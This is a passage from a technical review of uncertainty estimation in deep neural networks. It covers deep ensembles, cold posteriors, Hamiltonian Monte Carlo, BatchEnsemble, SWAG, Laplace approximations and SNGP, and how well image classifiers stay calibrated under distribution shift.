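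Wilson and Izmailov tested the argument on a small regression problem, using 200 combined runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a near-exact reference. An ensemble's predictions approached the reference as the ensemble grew to 50 networks. Variational inference's predictions hardly improved with more samples and were far too confident between clusters of data. Wilson and Izmailov also fitted a normal distribution around each ensemble member and drew 20 networks from each distribution. This lowered the NLL on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images without lengthening training, but predictions require about 20 times as much computation.

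The main objection is that adding members does not bring an ensemble arbitrarily close to the posterior, because each member is at a peak of the posterior and all members are weighted equally. Gillis and Trappenberg describe pulling each member toward its own random draw from the prior, which brings the ensemble closer to Bayesian inference. But McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, note that even ensembling methods that are guaranteed to converge have not beaten plain ensembles. Ensembles may therefore work well for some reason other than their resemblance to the posterior.

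### Cold posteriors

The Bayesian reading takes for granted that the exact average is worth approximating. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned this by sampling from sharpened versions of the posterior:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. At $T=0.5$ every training example counts twice, and the prior is squared. As $T$ approaches zero, only the best-fitting networks remain. (This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling acts on a classifier's logits.) If the prior and the likelihood are right, $T=1$ should predict best on average.

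Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a small text network trained on film reviews, using batches of data instead of the full training set. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Sharpening the posterior with temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy and NLL considerably, and even $T=0.0001$ beat the single network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had also sharpened their posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

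They then looked for the cause. Poor sampling seemed unlikely, because their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small synthetic problems and changing the batch size made little difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause. A network drawn at random from it tended to assign nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing the data. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

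Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, attributed the cold posterior effect to a mismatch between the usual priors and clean benchmarks. The priors imply that labels are noisy, but careful annotators would label most CIFAR-10 images the same way again. Lowering the temperature amounts to treating the labels as more reliable. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits the data. On both accounts, a cold posterior compensates for a badly specified model, so the effect isn't evidence against Bayesian averaging itself.

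### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at scale

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors, using a 20-layer ResNet and 40,960 CIFAR images. Each sample required 70,248 gradients over the whole training set. Three runs produced 720 samples and took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

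At $T=1$, the samples gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, with similar ECE. They also separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853. This contradicts the finding that the ordinary posterior predicts poorly. The cold posterior effect disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. Augmentation can't explain the earlier result on film reviews, because the text network did not use it. The two groups also used different priors for the film reviews, with variances of 1 and 1/40, but Izmailov and colleagues found that their results depended little on the prior's scale.

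The ranking reversed under corruption. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the worst method tested on the same 16 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images that Ovadia and colleagues had used, and a single ordinary network beat it when the corruption was severe. Lowering the temperature helped. In a follow-up that year, Izmailov and others traced the weakness to weights that the training data do not constrain. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, any weight on that pixel fits the data equally well, so the weight is as random under the posterior as under the prior. Noise in that corner then disturbs the predictions. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks such a weight towards zero.

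A reviewer of the 2019 study had suggested that exact Bayesian inference would stay calibrated under shift. The corruption results are evidence against this, although the sampling was not exact. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that the three runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, so they had not fully converged to the same distribution.

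The results also complicate the Bayesian explanation of ensembles. Ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than variational inference did, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued. But ensembles were much better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on corrupted images, so their robustness there can't come from approximating the Bayesian average well.

### Calibrated members, underconfident ensembles

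*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha et al., 2020) showed that comparisons between methods are misleading unless every method is recalibrated first. Suppose binary classifier A is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time, while B is always 78% confident and right 78% of the time. Their NLLs are 0.64 and 0.53, so B looks better. After temperature scaling, A's NLL falls to 0.50 and A wins. In the 2019 shift study, only the plain network had a temperature-scaled version, so differences between the other methods could partly reflect differences in average confidence that fitting a single temperature for each would remove.

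Recalibrating each member separately does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery pointed out in 2021 that an average of calibrated networks can be underconfident. For example, suppose three networks choose between two equally common classes, and each is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When all three agree, their average confidence is still 80%, but they are right about 98% of the time.

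| Votes | Share of inputs | Confidence of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80% |

Overall, the ensemble is right 89.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 70.4%. Averaging the members' predictions never raises average confidence above the members' own average, but it usually raises accuracy. Real networks share many errors, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is normally smaller. If the members are overconfident, as networks often are on corrupted images, raising accuracy relative to confidence improves calibration. This may partly explain why ensembles have low ECE under shift.

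The remedy is to fit a temperature to the ensemble's averaged prediction. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compared tuning the members individually with tuning the ensemble as a whole, using photographs, graph data, tabular data and news articles. On CIFAR-10, giving each member its own temperature lowered the members' expected calibration error (ECE) but raised the ensemble's. A single temperature chosen for the ensemble lowered its ECE on three of the four tasks but could raise it on the graph data.

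Early stopping gave the clearest benefit. Stopping all members when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving led to longer training and lowered the ensemble's error and NLL on every task. The individual members generally had worse calibration and higher NLL, so tuning based only on single networks would have stopped training too soon. Applying temperature scaling afterwards brought no significant further improvement.

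Choosing weight decay for the ensemble mattered less. It lowered the error on the graphs from 19.2% to 18.5% and on the tabular data from 3.31% to 3.16%, but raised the ECE on the tabular data from 0.001 to 0.004. It also requires training an ensemble for every candidate value, so joint early stopping seems more worthwhile.

### Ensembles against one larger network

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between members gives an ensemble anything that a more accurate single network lacks. They began with an exact identity for the Brier score:

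$$\text{BS(ensemble)} = \text{average BS(members)} - \text{variance of the members' probabilities}$$

where the variance is summed over classes. If two members give the correct one of two labels 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with an average of 0.82. The variance is 0.32, and the averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50. The variance therefore measures how much averaging helps.

Abe and colleagues then trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As in earlier studies, members disagreed more on shifted images. But when the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which individual members were equally uncertain, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount. Disagreement rose under shift because each member became less certain, so it gave almost no additional warning of the shift. The researchers showed that exact Bayesian inference would give higher variance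 on unfamiliar data even when individual uncertainty is the same, so ensemble members are not faithful samples from a posterior.

An ensemble of four small ResNets and a single wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs with the same classes. Both also improved on a single small ResNet for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

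A broader comparison used 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and the same relationship held for ensembles. The pattern was similar for NLL and the Brier score. Ensembles did better on shifted data by about as much as their results on ordinary data would suggest.

This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that doubling a network's width did not help on corrupted images, but the two studies chose their larger networks differently. Ovadia and colleagues set the width in advance and measured the results, while Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary data. If the wider ResNet of 2019 was no more accurate on clean images than the original, the later results would imply no gain on corrupted images either. Abe and colleagues also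 acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

The choice of calibration measure may matter too. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between a single network's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary data and its ECE on shifted data, so they used a measure based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Their results do not imply that two networks with equal accuracy will have equal ECE under shift. An ensemble remains a dependable way to improve on a single network, but its robustness is not evidence that disagreement among its members provides a special benefit.

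### What the spread between members estimates

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* analyses the spread with frequentist statistics, which asks how much a prediction would vary if one collected the data and trained the network again. For two classes and a large training set, the mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

in natural-logarithm units, where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the model's estimate. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.026 when $p$ is 0.95. The same error counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain, because more data could then remove more of the uncertainty.

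The study estimates this quantity by training networks on randomly reweighted versions of the data, with a whole ensemble for each version. That splits the total into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to random starts and ordering. An ordinary ensemble captures only the effect of random starts and ordering. The table expresses the other quantities as multiples of that part, using fitted slopes:

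| Data | Part due to the choice of data | Spread of an ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

These slopes imply that an ensemble's spread is roughly 78% of the full estimate on CIFAR-10 and 54% on the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. So ensembles capture most of the uncertainty on these tasks, but miss more where data are scarce. The proof that the full estimate approaches the Bayesian value assumes that some setting of the network describes the data exactly, which is doubtful for real networks.

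The study suggests that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. This is true of the error in the averaged prediction, but the spread of the members' predictions does not shrink as members are added. The spread is therefore closer to the uncertainty of a single network than to the ensemble's.

### El Niño forecasts in a warming climate

McAfee and Barnes report a case where disagreement did give a separate warning. They trained networks on simulated climates to predict the state of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, in four categories for each of the next 24 months. They trained one ensemble of 100 networks on only the simulated years 1850 to 1949, then tested it on separate simulations that ran to 2098 under strong warming.

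The ensemble was more accurate than any of its members for 1850 to 1949. But its NLL and Brier score were worse than the best member's for forecasts up to about three months ahead. The members were already well calibrated, so averaging their predictions made the ensemble underconfident. Temperature scaling largely corrected this.

From about 2040, disagreement between members rose along with their NLL. Their average entropy was much less informative. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly, so individual networks became more confident as they became less accurate. This differs from what Abe and colleagues found on photographs, possibly because long-range El Niño forecasts are very uncertain even on familiar data, while most photographs have a clear label. In short-range forecasts, where the outcome is more predictable, entropy and disagreement rose together.

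Disagreement among ensemble members still did not predict the size of the errors. It rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific at the start of the forecast, but performance deteriorated most for forecasts that began during La Niña, the Pacific's cool phase. Disagreement also cannot reveal a change in how the climate responds to given conditions if the inputs resemble the training data.

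## Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble, 2019 to 2026

An ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by $M$. When Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained an 18-layer ResNet, one network had 11.2 million weights and took 15 minutes. Four networks had 44.7 million and took 75 minutes. Researchers have tried to lower these costs by letting the members share most of their weights, by placing a distribution around one trained network, or by measuring how far an input is from the training data. (Evidential networks also need only one pass, and a single network can learn to imitate an ensemble's predictions.)

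### One weight matrix for all members

BatchEnsemble, from Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gives each layer one shared weight matrix $W$. Member $i$ adds only two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example,

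$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\circ\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\6&-8\end{pmatrix}$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 weights, so five separate ensemble members need 5,000,000. BatchEnsemble needs $1{,}000{,}000 + 5 \times (1{,}000 + 1{,}000) = 1{,}010{,}000$, 1% more than a single network.

The saving in computation is smaller because each member still needs its own multiplication by $W$. The program multiplies the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applies $W$, and multiplies the outputs by $s_i$, so it never has to build $W_i$. The members run together as one large batch, which is fast if the processor has spare capacity. Wen and colleagues found that, with four members, prediction was three times as fast as with a full ensemble. Training can be nearly as slow as training separate networks. It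 took Zamyatin and colleagues 61 minutes when every member saw every example.

On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble with four members classified 80.3% of images correctly, compared with 78.3% for one network and 81.0% for a full ensemble. Its gain over the single network was about three quarters of the full ensemble's, although it trained for 50% more passes than the single network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble was better calibrated than dropout as the corruption grew stronger.

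### Two evaluations in January 2026

Zamyatin and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using four members or four dropout passes for each method. They measured disagreement by mutual information, which they call Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Model | Mutual information, clean images | ECE, clean images | ECE, strongest corruption | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
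| Dropout | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The BatchEnsemble members' predictions hardly differed, and their average behaved like the output of a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, using a simple network without convolutions, the members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same label, even for corrupted digits or pictures of clothing.

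The members agree partly because they have little freedom to differ. In a layer with a million weights, each member has only about 2,000 numbers of its own. They could still disagree, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the training signal to the shared weights overwhelms the members' small differences.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on five tabular datasets and two time series. With ten members, BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles overall. On census data, it had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score, with 7,584 weights against the deep ensemble's 46,100. Some of the other ties are weak evidence for BatchEnsemble, because a single network did about as well as an ensemble by most measures on the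 breast cancer and speech-sound data.

One test created a shift in Californian housing data by keeping extreme values of two features out of the training set. The epistemic part of the variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble, so the BatchEnsemble members did disagree, but much less than those of the deep ensemble. Both methods overestimated their error, the deep ensemble by more. Their root mean squared error was about 0.18, or a mean squared error of 0.03, while the average predicted variance was 0.11 for BatchEnsemble and 0.42 for the deep ensemble.

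The two studies used different data and networks. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it harder for the members to diverge. They acknowledge that this can't explain the result on digits. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better image results of 2020 largely to wider networks and longer training.

The starting values may matter too. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of $r_i$ and $s_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 1, so about 98% of them started positive. Blørstad and colleagues used random signs, which give any two members opposite signs on about half their weights. They found no benefit from starting with orthogonal vectors instead. Neither study compared random signs with values around 1. Until someone tests these explanations separately, it makes sense to check the mutual information of a BatchEnsemble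 before relying on it.

### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, obtained many networks from a single training run. Their method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), uses the path that the weights take late in training:

1. Train a network, then continue with a high, constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around a good solution.
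2. Record the weights at regular intervals, such as once per pass through the data, and compute their average $\bar w$.
3. Compute the variance of each weight, and use the last $K$ deviations from the running average to estimate how the weights vary together.
4. Draw new networks from the resulting normal distribution and average their predictions.

The distribution is

$$\mathcal N\!\left(\bar w,\ \tfrac12\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\right)$$

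where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the separate variances and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ comes from the $K$ deviations. If a weight takes the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 along the path, for example, its average is 1.0 and its variance is 0.02.

SWAG takes less compute than an ensemble to train, but not to make predictions. Maddox and colleagues sampled 30 networks for each prediction, which takes six times as many passes as an ensemble of five. SWAG also stores about $K+2$ sets of weights.

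On clean CIFAR-100 images, SWAG had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. So one longer training run did nearly as well as five ordinary ones. Maddox and colleagues attributed SWAG's advantage over the ensemble of three to better calibration, but they did not apply temperature scaling to the ensembles. Doing so might have removed part of that advantage.

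SWAG can explore only the directions in which the weights moved during training, and Maddox and colleagues expect it to underestimate the variance in most other directions. It also stays near one solution, and Fort and colleagues had found that networks near the same solution make similar errors. Combining three SWAG runs lowered the NLL to 0.618, which suggests that separate starts still help. Wilson and Izmailov used the same approach, fitting a distribution around each ensemble member.

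### Last-layer Laplace and distant inputs

The Laplace approximation of 1992 derives a normal distribution from the curvature of the loss. Applying it only to the last layer keeps the Hessian manageable and works on a network that is already trained. This also addresses a fault of networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, the units of a ReLU network eventually stop switching on or off, and the logits become linear functions of distance. If one logit grows faster than the others, the gap between them keeps growing and the softmax confidence approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this happens in almost every direction. Temperature scaling only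 delays the effect, because it divides the growing gap by a fixed number.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights sets a limit below 1 for two classes. Let $\phi$ be the features that reach the last layer, and let its weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The probability of one class is approximately

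$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

Doubling a large $\phi$ doubles the numerator, but it also nearly doubles the denominator, so $z$ levels off. With one feature and a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the confidence is:

| Feature value | Fixed weight | Distribution over the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
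| 3 | 0.953 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.954 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.960 |

In this example, the confidence still rises with distance, but never above about 0.96. A standard deviation of 1 would lower that limit to 0.83, but would also lower the confidence at a feature value of 3 to 0.80. The distribution therefore has to be wide enough to limit confidence on distant inputs without causing too much underconfidence on familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues used images of random noise to help choose the width.

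They then tested CIFAR-10 networks on noise with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. The ordinary network had an average confidence of 98.7% and an AUROC of 0.109. Last-layer Laplace lowered the confidence to 17.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and separated the noise perfectly. This was a favourable test because noise had also been used for tuning. The gains were much smaller on real images, where the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964. On the ten-class task of recognising handwritten digits, the method still had 99.9% confidence on the scaled noise, so the two-class guarantee doesn't reliably extend to more classes.

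The extra computation was small. Fitting the distribution for CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. But Kristiadi and colleagues did not compare the method with a deep ensemble or measure calibration on corrupted images.

### Feature collapse

A distribution over the last layer can only use information that the earlier layers preserve. Suppose a network learns to separate circles from squares by counting corners. A photograph of a blank wall has no corners, so it gets the same feature value as a circle, and no last layer could distinguish the two. This is an example of feature collapse, in which different kinds of input receive the same internal representation. Ordinary training doesn't discourage it, because discarding details that don't help separate the known classes doesn't increase the loss on the training data.

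*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates the effect on points in two interlocking crescents. The output layer was a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points. It remained certain far from the crescents when the earlier layers were unconstrained, but became uncertain there when those layers had to preserve distances.

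### SNGP

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, combine distance-preserving layers with a Gaussian-process output in the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It relies on the structure of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, $h(x)=x+g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, with $\alpha<1$, then

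$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

and the block can't map different inputs to the same point. The guarantee weakens with depth. For $\alpha=0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58 times. Liu and colleagues also relax the limit in practice, because a strict one reduces accuracy, and real networks usually compress their inputs. Distances are therefore only roughly preserved.

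In the output layer, the similarity between two feature vectors a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2}$. With a single noise-free training point, the variance of the Gaussian process at distance $d$ from that point is $1-e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, so SNGP approximates the process with 1,024 random cosine features and a Laplace approximation over their weights. A high variance then shrinks the logits, much as in the last-layer formula above. Prediction takes one pass, and *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, reports only a small increase in prediction time over an ordinary network.

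### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) trains a network with spectral normalisation and keeps its ordinary softmax output, then separately fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on an uncertainty software library, a low density under the combined distribution indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

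Suppose the only feature has a mean of 0 in the first class and 2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a value of 1, the softmax gives each class a probability of 0.5 and the density is high, so the input is ambiguous but familiar. At a value of 10, the softmax gives the second class a probability of almost 1, but the density is only about $10^{-15}$, so the input is unfamiliar.

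The method depends on features that haven't collapsed. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that densities fitted to the features of LeNet and VGG, which lack residual connections, failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. An earlier density method that did not address feature collapse reached an AUROC of only 0.74 when distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Liu and colleagues also consider that such density models require too many computing resources for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the covariance matrices alone would have about four billion entries.

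### Detection and calibration compared

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with ten-pass dropout and a ten-network ensemble. They trained all the models on CIFAR-10 using the same wide ResNet design, and the figures are averages over ten runs. IsoMax+ trains a single network to place each input's features near a prototype of its class.

| Model | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
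|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.153 | 1.042 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| IsoMax+ | 0.439 | 1.276 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
| Gaussian-process output only | 0.100 | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Dropout | 0.099 | 0.829 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.092 | 0.768 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.590 | 0.967 | 0.920 |

SNGP came close to the ensemble's calibration on corrupted images and was better at detecting house numbers, with a fraction of the computation. The ensemble was more accurate on corrupted images, at 80.4% against 79.3%, and better at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images. An ensemble of SNGP networks had less than half the calibration error of either, so the Gaussian-process output can also improve an ensemble. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which might have reduced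 some of the same overconfidence.

Nearly all of SNGP's improvement came from its output layer. Removing spectral normalisation barely changed any score, although it mattered on the two-dimensional toy data. Residual connections may already prevent enough feature collapse on these images, which would also fit the failures of LeNet and VGG, which lack such connections. But Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that estimates from single-pass methods are sensitive to architecture and training, so spectral normalisation may still be needed elsewhere.

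The table also shows that a method can improve detection of unfamiliar inputs without improving calibration on shifted ones, or the reverse. IsoMax+ detected CIFAR-100 images slightly better than the ensemble did, but it was severely underconfident, with an ECE of 0.525 even on clean images. AUROC doesn't reflect this underconfidence because it depends only on ranking. Dropout was much better calibrated than the plain network on corrupted images but no better at detecting house numbers, and Zamyatin and colleagues found the same with a smaller network.

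Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses a density score to detect unfamiliar inputs and takes its class probabilities separately, from the softmax output. The score can flag a badly blurred photograph, but if the network gives the wrong label 95% confidence, the score doesn't change that number. A hospital could use the score to decide which scans to send to a radiologist, but it would need another method to correct the probabilities on the rest.

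## Calibration under shift in newer models and in regression, 2021 to 2026

The image classifiers in the 2019 shift study were convolutional networks trained from scratch, and all became less well calibrated as the images became more degraded. By 2021, the most accurate classifiers used other architectures, and many were pretrained on hundreds of millions of images. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether the earlier findings still applied.

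### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families. Their main comparison covered seven of these families:

| Family | Design | Training before or on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (vision transformer) | Transformer that reads an image as a series of patches | Large labelled image collections |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers, no convolutions | Large labelled image collections |
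| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled image collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images with billions of hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images paired with text |
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | ImageNet only |

Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were among the best calibrated models on clean ImageNet images. As corruption grew stronger, their ECE rose more slowly than that of the other families, both before and after temperature scaling on clean data. They were also better calibrated than the other families on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, on drawings and cartoons of the same classes, and on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

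In the 2019 study, good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones, but in the 2021 comparison by Minderer and colleagues it mostly did. Both results can be true because the 2019 study compared uncertainty methods on the same network, while the 2021 study compared different networks.

Within most families, larger models were slightly less well calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption. One large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Minderer and colleagues compared the cost of using the two models if a person could check doubtful images at a fixed price. The larger, more accurate model cost less at every price and rate of checking they tried, so the smaller model's 0.007 advantage in ECE was a poor reason to choose it.

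The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer BiT network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that avoiding convolutions improves calibration, but the families differ in too many other ways to be sure, and later results on medical images count against it.

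### Newer classifiers that are underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older classifiers (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

On clean ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but had higher calibration error. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The error came from underconfidence, whereas neural networks are usually overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, making ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two.

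Under the shift to ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On artificially corrupted images, the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption grew stronger, even though their accuracy also fell.

A hypothetical two-class network shows how this can happen. On clean images, its confidence is always 77% and it is right 86% of the time. On shifted images, its confidence is always 67% and it is right 65% of the time.

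| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Confidence after temperature scaling | Gap after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9 points | 86% | 0 points |
| Shifted | 65% | 67% | 2 points | 74% | 9 points |

Confidence fell by 10 points, less than half the 21-point fall in accuracy. Calibration improved only because the network had been underconfident before the shift, and a somewhat stronger shift would leave it overconfident. Lower ECE under shift is therefore not evidence that a network's confidence falls as much as its accuracy does.

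The last two columns of the table show why recalibration can then do harm. A temperature of about 0.67 is right for the clean images, but it also raises confidence on the shifted ones, where confidence was already slightly too high. The same thing happened to EVA, whose ECE after temperature scaling was 0.018 higher than without correction at severity 4 and 0.034 higher at severity 5. More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression, also worsened its calibration at these severities. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped on ImageNet-V2 but did harm on the much harder photographs of ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident, benefited on both.

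Even after recalibration, the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, so their initial underconfidence does not fully explain the difference between the generations.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues had already found one underconfident model family, a set of EfficientNets. It was also the only family they tested that used label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct label to the others. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct label is 0.91 instead of 1. They then trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing. Without recalibration, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They recommend training without smoothing and recalibrating afterwards.

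Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause in the newer models, but they list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as candidates. Pretraining data alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the older ViT was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

### Medical and satellite images

The ranking changed when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the networks on medical images. They used breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets.

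On corrupted skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the stability seen on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar images rather than from the architecture. Fine-tuning may also have removed the networks' initial underconfidence, which would also make ECE rise with the error rate. In either case, low ECE on shifted ImageNet photographs is weak evidence that a network will be well calibrated on a hospital's scans.

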